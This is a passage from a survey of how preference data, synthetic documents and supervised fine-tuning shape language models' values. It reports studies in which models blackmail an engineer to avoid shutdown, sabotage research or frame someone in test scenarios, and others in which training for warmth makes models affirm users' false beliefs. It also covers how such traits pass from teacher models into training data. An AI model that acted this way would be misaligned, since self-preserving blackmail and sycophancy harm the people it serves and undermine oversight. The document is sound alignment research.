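The published samples are messier than this suggests. To the question "What can we do to fight climate change?", the supporting response lists strategies, while the opposing one warns of job losses and calls for "balanced approaches". These responses differ in format as well as position, since one is a list and the other is an argument. Another prompt is a factual question about the major debates over reproductive rights in the United States. The supporting response describes pro-choice advocates and adds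 "like myself". A model trained to prefer responses like this may learn to volunteer an opinion when the user only wanted information.

Bhatia and colleagues list the value for their topic on race as "racism", so the "supporting" response is meant to favour racism. If the supporting response is marked as chosen for every topic, the dataset rewards an odd mix of support for immigration, the death penalty and racism. This does little harm in an experiment that analyses each topic separately, but anyone reusing the pairs to train a model for the public should decide for each topic which response to mark as chosen.

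### Existing pairs, selected and relabelled

When a model writes new responses, they also reflect its own habits. Other researchers had made models more empathetic by having GPT-4 rephrase existing responses, and Arora and colleagues object that this risks passing on GPT-4's values along with the empathy. They instead pooled four preference datasets, left the responses unchanged, and had their labelling model list the values in each one. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it, and swapped the labels if that response was the rejected one.

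They often had to swap the chosen and rejected labels. In the honesty set, 17,197 of the 31,483 pairs (55%) had the honest response marked as rejected, perhaps because a response that admits ignorance counts as honest but is less useful. Each swapped pair rewards a response that some earlier judge thought was worse, which could lower the quality of the trained model's answers. But when about half the pairs are swapped, general quality favors the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. These differences largely cancel out, so the target value is one of the few differences that recur. The cancellation is weaker in the violence set, where 64% of the pairs were swapped.

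Selecting examples from existing data takes little work, but it is limited to values that the data already contains. Arora and colleagues required at least 500 examples of a value, and their 15 sets range from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. If training on the empathy set changes a model more than training on the violence set does, the difference in the amount of data could be the whole reason. Drawing samples of equal size from each set would remove this problem.

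The human check of the labels, described earlier, was also incomplete, because the annotators looked only at chosen responses. A pair teaches empathy only if its rejected response lacks empathy, and nobody checked that. Selecting responses from UltraFeedback spreads the influence of the models that write training data over many models but doesn't remove it, because models wrote those responses too.

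### Drafts revised against principles

When no existing data shows the behaviour a developer wants, a model can draft examples of it and then revise them. Constitutional AI used this method, starting from harmful answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) used revision on a harder problem and compared enough versions of the data to show which steps mattered.

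The problem was how Claude 4 models behaved when acting as agents. In a set of fictional test scenarios, an AI gets a chance to pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The main figure is the average rate of unethical behaviour across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. It measures a model's behaviour in these tests rather than the values it states.

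Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate scenarios much like the test and respond to them. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option, leaving about 10,000 (30 million tokens). Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right action in a very similar situation. Filtering by scores from the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well.

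They then changed what the assistant said alongside the action. They added instructions to the system prompt when generating responses and removed them before training. The best version of these instructions described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. They again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. The rate fell to about 3%.

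The assistant declines in both datasets, so declining cannot explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the ethical reasoning in the responses, meaning the explanation a user would see, since they had turned off the model's hidden reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but the added instructions also introduced particular commitments, such as openness and deference to human decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference came from giving reasons at all or from the particular reasons given.

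Training on scenarios that resemble the test carries a further risk. The test score can improve while behaviour elsewhere stays the same, and then the test no longer reveals the problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why people with knowledge of the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The pipeline has six steps:

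1. Split the constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt, with guidance on quality, and improve it.
5. Generate a response under a system prompt that encourages agreement with the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

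| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned action in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| No added data | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for the right action (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
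| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated alignment assessment, which is stronger evidence of general improvement than the test scenarios alone.

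Almost all of the gain depended on the final rewrite. Without it the rate was 19%, barely better than no training, while leaving out the prompt revision made no difference beyond the margin of error. This is a little puzzling, because step 5 already puts the principles into the system prompt, and a similar instruction was enough to reach 3% on the test-like scenarios. Perhaps examples have to be very good to help unless they closely resemble the test, but the experiments don't show whether this is right.

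Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash and came to a similar view of the rewrite. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), the team advises anyone on a limited budget to save the best model for critique and rewriting, based on experience rather than systematic comparisons. It suspects that flaws are easier to see in a finished response than to avoid while writing one. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could draft and revise in one step, so the 19% may be specific to Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer.

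### Documents and stories about the character

A document can set out a model's whole character, including the reasons behind it and how its parts fit together, whereas advice examples convey principles one case at a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company replaced its earlier list of standalone principles because it believes a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it well in new situations. Anthropic also wrote the constitution partly for use in producing training data.

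Synthetic document training usually happens before the model learns to chat, and the texts look like ordinary web pages, papers or fiction. One sample in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is an article about an exercise in which an AI could report a subtle security flaw or stay silent. Other researchers have used the method to teach a single value, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026).

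Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Documents about well-behaved AIs are an attempt to change what the model falls back on, and so how it behaves.

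Their document pipeline works in layers to keep the texts varied. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, and drafts several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude with access to the constitution reviews and rewrites every draft, and a last step scores the results and removes poor ones. The instructions call for some critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones. They prohibit invented facts about the world, and any quotation from Claude has to be consistent with the constitution.

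The stories serve a different purpose because a narrator can describe what a character thinks and feels while making a decision, as well as the decision itself. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in hard conversations. Adding the stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

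Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table because they cover blackmail alone and the experiments began with base models instead of the finished Claude Sonnet 4. However, the document sets were far larger than the advice dataset, and the blackmail rate was still falling as they grew to 350 million tokens.

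#### Why documents taught the content better than chat

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by having Claude turn every document in each set into a chat, in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased version of the text. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

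Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand the result, but they offer a hypothesis. During pretraining, a model absorbs facts from documents that describe the world. Chat training mostly teaches it how the assistant should use what it already knows. If the assistant in a training chat states facts that are new to the model, the model could learn those facts, or it could learn that the assistant makes things up when users ask about its values. A document doesn't suggest that second lesson. Google DeepMind also found that documents taught Gemini to state its intended traits much more effectively than chat examples alone.

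#### Reciting principles without acting on them

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on thousands of documents about a constitution might learn to quote it without otherwise changing its behavior. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training.

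In reply, Kutasov and colleagues point out that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

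Other groups have also found that models can know something without reliably acting on it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that models recalled facts from documents when asked but often ignored them during tasks. Setting the documents in situations closer to the task helped.

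The clearest case is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. The models were then fine-tuned on assignments where the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, where 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the cheaper crew over the correct one, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. This second model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the first, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

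Baines and colleagues also found that the documents' content matters. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models on examples that covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses, which appeared only in the documents, from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models. The improvement shrank when they replaced worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions of AIs following them. Documents should therefore show the character acting on each principle. Google DeepMind's team plans each document around a trait, the action that shows it and the reason for that action.

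The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the more speculative objection that capable models will recognise these texts as fabricated and may come to distrust the people who made them. A commenter on the essay replied that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic, and cited an experiment in which the reliability of a document's source hardly affected what models learned. Honest labelling seems worth trying, since it would take little effort. The experiment is weaker evidence about future models, which may be better at spotting fabricated text.

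### Pairs followed by self-description

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete training method in *Open Character Training* that combines preference pairs with text the model writes about itself. They applied it to three small open models and 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. Each character starts from a handwritten constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

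The first stage is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. Its answers become the chosen responses, and the student's answers to the same prompts, given without the constitution, become the rejected ones. Some prompts come from a general dataset. For the rest, the researchers write several by hand for each statement in the constitution and have another model produce more like them. They then use DPO to train the student on the chosen and rejected responses.

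The student wrote the rejected responses as it normally would, so the contrast targets its actual habits. However, GLM wrote the chosen responses, so the two responses in each pair also differ in style. Because this difference is consistent across pairs, the student learns GLM's style along with the character.

DPO can also lower the probability of a chosen response, and Maiya and colleagues add a term to the loss that raises it directly. Google DeepMind ran into this problem with similar pairs, where ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected responses extremely improbable. A bounded version of DPO fixed that but gave no consistent advantage over SFT, and the team concluded that it wasn't worth the effort.

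The second stage is introspection. The distilled student answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing both sides in character. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to add detail that the constitution leaves out. One Llama model, trained to be nonchalant, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The conversations were much more varied than the biographies, and Maiya and colleagues found that this variety improved the model's later writing.

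GLM 4.5 Air, acting as judge, rated the fully trained models more coherent than models with distillation alone in 75% to 88% of comparisons. The characters were also more robust to adversarial prompts. GLM had also written the chosen responses, so its preference for trained models over merely prompted ones is somewhat doubtful. The comparison with distillation alone is more reliable because both models had learned from GLM.

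### Checks before training

Problems in the data are much easier to fix before training than after. The value gap is a good first check for preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had a gap close to zero, while many of their own pairs had a large one. Pairs with a large gap can also differ in length and tone, so length and tone need comparing too. For documents and SFT examples, a judge can score the stance of each text individually.

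Reading a sample can catch problems that other checks miss. Apollo Research's team suggests generating about five documents, correcting the instructions, and repeating until the documents are good before producing the full set. Bhatia and colleagues read 100 finished pairs to confirm that each response took its assigned side.

Some faults show up only across the whole dataset. Apollo's team eventually found that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in its synthetic data. Google DeepMind's team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests, to teach it "appropriate agency". Each example was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

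The team now checks the training examples for recurring patterns in three passes. A model lists the patterns it finds in batches of examples, the team merges those that appear in more than one batch, and a judge model counts each one across a larger sample. One pattern was opening with emotional validation. After the team removed the examples that did this and retrained the model, the share of its responses that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. Its score on a test of whether it confirms users' delusions hardly changed, so test scores alone would not have revealed the habit.

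Varied prompts help prevent such habits. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a list of faults to remove from its prompts: system prompts that always begin with "You are", users who introduce themselves by name, and messages longer and better organised than people usually write. The mixture also needs prompts where the trait is irrelevant. If every example calls for the trait, the model can reduce its loss by showing it everywhere. Google DeepMind's team mixed in ordinary chat data for this reason, and because its synthetic examples, which contained no tool calls, had made the model worse at using tools.

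Finally, each example should include a record of which model and version wrote the prompt, the draft and the rewrite, and which one judged the result. A teacher model can pass on traits that nobody sees in the text, and without a record developers can't trace those traits or keep the teacher out of the later evaluation. The record should also include any system prompt used during generation, because developers usually delete these prompts before training, and the finished dataset then doesn't show which principles the model was following.

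## Supervised fine-tuning: how it sets a model's starting values

Developers choose most SFT examples, such as clear explanations, working code and polite replies, to make the model generally useful. Training on them also changes the model's stated values, often within a few hundred steps, and every later training stage starts from those changed values.

### Why imitation changes stated values

If a user asks for a short essay on immigration and the example response praises what immigrants contribute, the model learns to praise them too, along with the grammar and essay structure. The SFT objective doesn't separate the features that make the response useful from those that make it take a side.

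A simplified calculation gives an idea of where this leads. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training examples on contested questions are neutral, and that the model currently answers such questions neutrally with probability $q$. The part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

$$\ell(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Whatever the model's starting position, training pulls it towards the proportions in the data. The loss has no penalty for leaving the starting point, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the model moves.

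Liu and colleagues used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, from almost never matching the Democratic answer to almost always matching it. They then fine-tuned each copy again on new mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. Each copy reached equal agreement with the two parties when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic, so the first round of training had little lasting effect on this measure.

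In the calculation, $p$ is the share of examples on the topic, not of all examples. A dataset that is 97% code and recipes can still set a model's position on immigration if the few examples about immigration lean one way. When Liu and colleagues diluted their opinion data with general task data, the trained models still exaggerated the imbalance between the two groups.

A model's stated values can shift even when the training data contains no contested questions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings each answer 5,000 questions from WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning), MMLU (academic knowledge) or GSM8K (school mathematics), then fine-tuned three smaller models on the answers. For every dataset and student model, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. The agreement score is sensitive to the order of the answer options, so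 the students may have partly inherited a habit of choosing high or low numbers. This explanation is less convincing for GSM8K, where the teachers wrote free text.

### Two ordinary datasets, two different profiles

Bhatia and colleagues tested the effect of popular instruction data that nobody had selected for its values. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two datasets, with three passes over each. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and its English portion supplied 255,751 training examples. Alpaca is synthetic. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, expanded 175 human-written examples into a large set of tasks and answers, and 46,801 of these were used for training.

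After fine-tuning on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. That is roughly the first saved checkpoint, so the change may have been even faster. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same base model's neutral share rose by only 0.01, while its share of supportive answers rose by 0.15. Changes were generally larger and faster on WildChat for the other models and topics too.

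To see whether the data could explain this, Bhatia and colleagues searched WildChat and Alpaca for examples similar in meaning to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify each example's stance. They found that 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the sampled Alpaca examples supported the topic in question.

| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Chatbot users | A model, from 175 human-written examples |
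| Who wrote the responses | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 |
| Main stance in the sampled examples | 72.3% neutral | 67% supportive |
| Change in neutral answers on immigration, Llama 3 3B | +0.38 | +0.01 |
| Change in supportive answers on immigration, Llama 3 3B | Not the main change | +0.15 |

The neutrality in WildChat probably comes from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take positions. Most of the neutral examples were refusals, so a model trained on them may mainly learn to refuse. Alpaca's supportive lean may be a form of the agreeableness common in synthetic instruction data, which is also a source of sycophancy.

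The match between data and outcome is only suggestive, because it rests on two datasets. WildChat has over five times as many examples as Alpaca, and its prompts and teacher are different, so the mix of stances may not explain the whole difference in outcome. Still, the difference is in the direction that the calculation above predicts. Bhatia and colleagues also found no loss of ability on standard tests such as MMLU, so a developer who checked only for usefulness would not have noticed that the model's values had changed.

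### What pretraining has already supplied

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied both pretraining and post-training in three model families whose training data is public. They had language models label hundreds of thousands of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, and compared the data's positions on eight policy issues with the models' positions.

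OLMo 3's SFT data had about 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in its main pretraining data. Only about 2.6% of the SFT documents were political. Across the eight issues, positions in the training data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers ($r = 0.88$), but for most of the models, this correlation existed before SFT and persisted through the later stages.

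This seems to conflict with the idea that SFT sets a model's values, but the two studies measure different things. Ceron and colleagues score the balance between support and opposition, using only the statements a model answers. Before SFT, a model might support a policy in 40% of its answers, oppose it in 20% and be neutral in the rest. If SFT reduced support to 20% and opposition to 10%, Bhatia and colleagues would record a rise in neutrality from 40% to 70%, but the ratio of support to opposition would still be two to one. Perhaps pretraining largely determines which side a model tends to favour and SFT determines how readily it takes a side, though Alpaca's effect on support suggests that the two roles aren't fully separate.

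A correlation over eight issues also can't establish what caused the models' positions. Pretraining corpora resemble one another politically, and much of the SFT data comes from models trained on similar corpora. Separating these influences would require an experiment that changes the pretraining data, which is expensive.

### How much of the finished model comes from SFT

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more direct comparison using production models. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data and compared them with the released versions, which had also been through the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

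One test used short alignment dilemmas, and a judge model recorded how often each model chose wrongly and how often it seemed to realise it was being tested. Other tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, and cheating on a programming task scored by a timer. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had judge models look for unwanted behaviours. On all of these tests, the SFT-only models' results were very close to those of the released models.

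The result surprised the team, which now regards SFT as a "high leverage place to intervene". The team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and warns that future Gemini models may differ. The judges probably produced many false positives on the user prompts. Most of these tests concern conduct rather than stated opinions, so they support the general importance of SFT more than any conclusion about a model's views on, say, immigration.

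The experiment shows that the later stages weren't needed to produce these properties. It doesn't separate SFT's contribution from pretraining's, and the team credits the two together. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed indirectly, since any effect it had on the teacher that wrote the SFT responses could reach the new model through imitation.

The results for OLMo 3 differ on the later stages. Researchers gave its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model the forced-choice test of 265 values, described earlier, at five points: after pretraining, after SFT on reasoning examples, after SFT on instructions, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The ranking of values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. Reasoning SFT changed it less, and reinforcement learning changed it least, possibly because the rewards at that stage came only from tasks that could be checked automatically.

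The two large changes also went in opposite directions. SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples, moved cautious values such as age-appropriateness up the ranking. DPO moved them down again, and the final model gave safety little priority. Because rankings on this test largely follow a model's tendency to refuse, the model may have just become more likely to refuse and then less likely, rather than changing many values separately. Even so, a developer who measured OLMo's values only after SFT would have been wrong about the finished model.

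### Why deleting the offending examples often fails

Many unwanted traits that a model learns from SFT data are hard to remove by deleting the examples that show them and training again.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tested data filtering on a small version of OLMo 3's SFT, with about 25,000 examples. They scored every example for its likely contribution to a behaviour, using a judge model and several methods based on the model's internal activity and gradients. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Targeted removal clearly worked better than random removal for refusal, but it was generally no better for a liberal lean, "on the one hand, on the other hand" answers, or telling users that their feelings are valid.

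Filtering by these scores can evidently work when a trait comes from a distinct, recognisable batch of data. To check the scoring methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of harmful financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. A model trained on this mix gave broadly misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge scored worst reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

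The other behaviours don't seem to have such a source. Training on coding problems alone brought out the liberal lean and the two-sided answers. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any chat-like training brings that character out. Their starting model had been trained on a good deal of assistant-style data before SFT. When they started from an earlier checkpoint without that data, filtering worked somewhat better. They trained only a small set of added weights on 1% of the SFT data, so a full run might give different results.

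#### Tests of the possible explanations

In a follow-up to the Gemini comparison, Google DeepMind's team set out seven hypotheses for why filtering fails and tested them on three traits of SFT-only Gemini:

- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it's wrong.
- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
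- **Blackmail:** the model blackmails someone in a contrived test scenario.

The team replaced one component of the training at a time. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, varying only the source of the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model showed date confusion and blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared with OLMo's original responses, which came from other models. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave similar results. Since only the responses varied, they must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to OLMo's prompts, and the source of the responses had little effect on it.

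| Hypothesis | What the tests suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Text with no visible trace of the trait passes it on between models with the same starting weights ("subliminal learning") | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The data tells the model it is Gemini, and it adopts whatever it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
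| The remaining examples suggest a character who would also have the trait | Still possible |
| The data doesn't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion, but not the main cause of the other two |
| The selection of prompts produces the trait, whoever answers them | The same |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Not for blackmail or date confusion |

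The team then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For blackmail, these were the 540 prompts (about 5% of the total) where either teacher's response involved role-play, and for date confusion, the 734 where a response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses on these prompts alone was enough to produce the trait, and using OLMo's responses on them and Gemini's on the rest removed it. But deleting these prompts had almost no effect.

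This makes sense if a model generalises from whatever examples remain. After deletion, the data has no examples of how to handle role-play, so the student extends the habits it learned from Gemini's other responses. A replacement response gives it a different behaviour to learn. The experiments don't settle whether the student infers a whole character or just learns milder versions of the trait.

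#### Replication with open models

Conmy (2026), in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, repeated much of this with publicly available models. In one case, Conmy used Qwen3.5-9B, which actively denies documented facts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government about 44% of the time. Qwen answered 20,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT distribution, and Conmy trained Llama-3.2-3B on the answers. A classifier found only four China-sensitive examples among them. Even with those removed, Llama denied about 35% of the facts after training, up from about 1% before.

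Adding data worked much better. Conmy wrote 660 prompts about China and had a more honest model, Gemma 3 27B, answer them. With these answers in the training data, the student's rate fell to about 5%. When Qwen answered the same prompts instead, the rate rose to 48%. Roughly 3% of the training data therefore determined the outcome. However, because the added answers covered the same subject as the test, they may have corrected the student's behavior on that subject without changing the broader tendency behind it.

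The blackmail result was similar. Training another chat model on Gemma 4's responses raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, and replacing their responses with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 9%. When Conmy tried to pass the trait to a Qwen base model instead, almost none of it transferred, so a model doesn't always inherit its teacher's traits.

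A much stricter filter that removed nearly twice as many examples lowered the average score for negative emotion only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Conmy also removed every response that mentioned Gemma or Google. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as negative, which is further evidence against the idea that it was acting out a known identity.

These findings agree well, but they come from overlapping groups. Conmy co-wrote the first Gemini post, and two other members of DeepMind's team supervised Rosser and Lee. Replications by unconnected researchers, particularly on political and moral positions, would strengthen the case.

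### Setting values at this stage

An SFT dataset's values should be profiled before any training. A random sample is inefficient because, in data like OLMo's, 1,000 examples would include about 26 political ones, of which perhaps four would lean right. It's better to search for examples close in meaning to the evaluation questions, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and have a judge classify each as supporting, opposing, balanced or refusing. The profile should give the number of relevant examples as well as the percentage in each category.

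Profiling the training data by topic can miss what a student model will inherit from its teacher, as the four China-sensitive examples show. The developer should therefore ask the teacher the same evaluation questions. If the teacher has an unwanted lean, even its answers to mathematics or coding questions may pass some of it on, and changing the teacher may work better than filtering the data more strictly.

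Researchers have also tried to predict from the data how training will change a model's values, by comparing each example response with what the model would have said before training. The predictions were generally better than chance on OLMo and several other models, and using 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as using all of it. Much of the success came from predicting whether the model would refuse more or less often, so the method can't yet replace a trial training run.

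If the profile shows a problem, rewriting the responses is usually better than deleting them. The prompts stay in the dataset, and a model with the desired values answers them again. If there are too few relevant examples, new ones can be added. Deletion is still reasonable for excess refusals and for a batch of data with a known fault.

A short trial run can then test the new mixture, since much of the change may appear early. The test needs at least one comparison run on the unmodified data. If the trial model's values are wrong, developers should correct them in the SFT data, because the responses there show the model directly what to say. They should ask the model the same questions again after preference optimisation, which reversed part of SFT's effect in OLMo.

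## Unintended effects on other values

Training a model towards one value usually changes others too. Values appear together in the text that models learn from, so a model that learns to sound warmer may also learn to agree with users more. A teacher model can also pass on traits through data that never mentions them. Measuring only the target value would miss these changes.

### Values that change together

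Arora and colleagues used their 15 value-specific datasets to train eight open models from three families, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. Some were base models, and others had already had SFT or further post-training. Each DPO run trained a model on the dataset for one value. They then added a system prompt telling the trained model to express that value, and compared its responses with those of the original model.

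In some models, the system prompt accounted for much of the effect. The table gives the share of responses that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Model | Original | Prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

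Arora and colleagues measured side effects with DPO and the prompt together, so in the Instruct models the prompt may have caused more of those effects than the training did. The base models provide better evidence about training, because the prompt alone had almost no effect on them, but most of the published side-effect results are averages over all eight models.

Arora and colleagues list the five values that the trained models expressed most often, to show which values appeared together. Training for creativity put innovation near the top of the list. Respect and transparency appeared alongside honesty, fairness alongside justice, and understanding alongside empathy. Some of these are near-synonyms, so the labelling model may have counted one change as two. The lists also rank values by how common they were, not by how much they rose. In the base models, empathy was in the top five for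 12 of the other 14 target values, including violence. That probably reflects how common empathy is in the preference data more than any link between empathy and violence.

Training also changed how often the models refused 500 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the originals, and those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity lowered refusals more than training for violence or deception did, perhaps because a model trained for creativity treats a harmful request as a writing task. The test includes only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the models that refused more would also refuse harmless ones.

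The broadest side effect was on human-like language, which Arora and colleagues measured with AnthroBench. It covers 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have shared a user's experience. Whichever of the 15 values they were trained on, the models expressed more empathy and validated users more than the originals did. Training for empathy also made models more likely to write as if they were sentient and had emotions. Training for humour led Mistral's Instruct model to claim to have a physical form.

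Even training on violence and deception made models more validating, so the values themselves are probably not the whole cause. Training on any selection of the preference data, which consists of ordinary chatbot responses, might have this effect. So might a system prompt that asks the model to display some value. Training on randomly chosen pairs, with and without a neutral prompt, would help separate these explanations. Standard ability tests would not have revealed the change, because scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly moved.

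### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied a single value with better controls in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a model rewrite each response in warmer language while keeping its content. They then used SFT to train five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewrites.

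The tests covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. Training the models to be warmer raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The largest increase was 8.6 points, on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions.

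The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. Overall, they were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

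Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter responses, but adjusting for length left a 7.0-point gap in error rates. The most useful control was training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning as such doesn't explain the errors.

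The researchers hypothesize that warm language in human-written text tends to accompany softened truths and a reluctance to contradict, so training a model to write more warmly also makes it soften truths and avoid contradiction more often. This seems likely, but the rewriting could also have weakened corrections in the training data, so that the models learned to agree from direct examples. Comparing the factual claims before and after rewriting would show whether that happened.

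The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, but Arora and colleagues found more refusals after training for empathy. The two studies used different training methods, and only Arora and colleagues combined training with a prompt in their main comparison. A side effect found with one method may not appear with another.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

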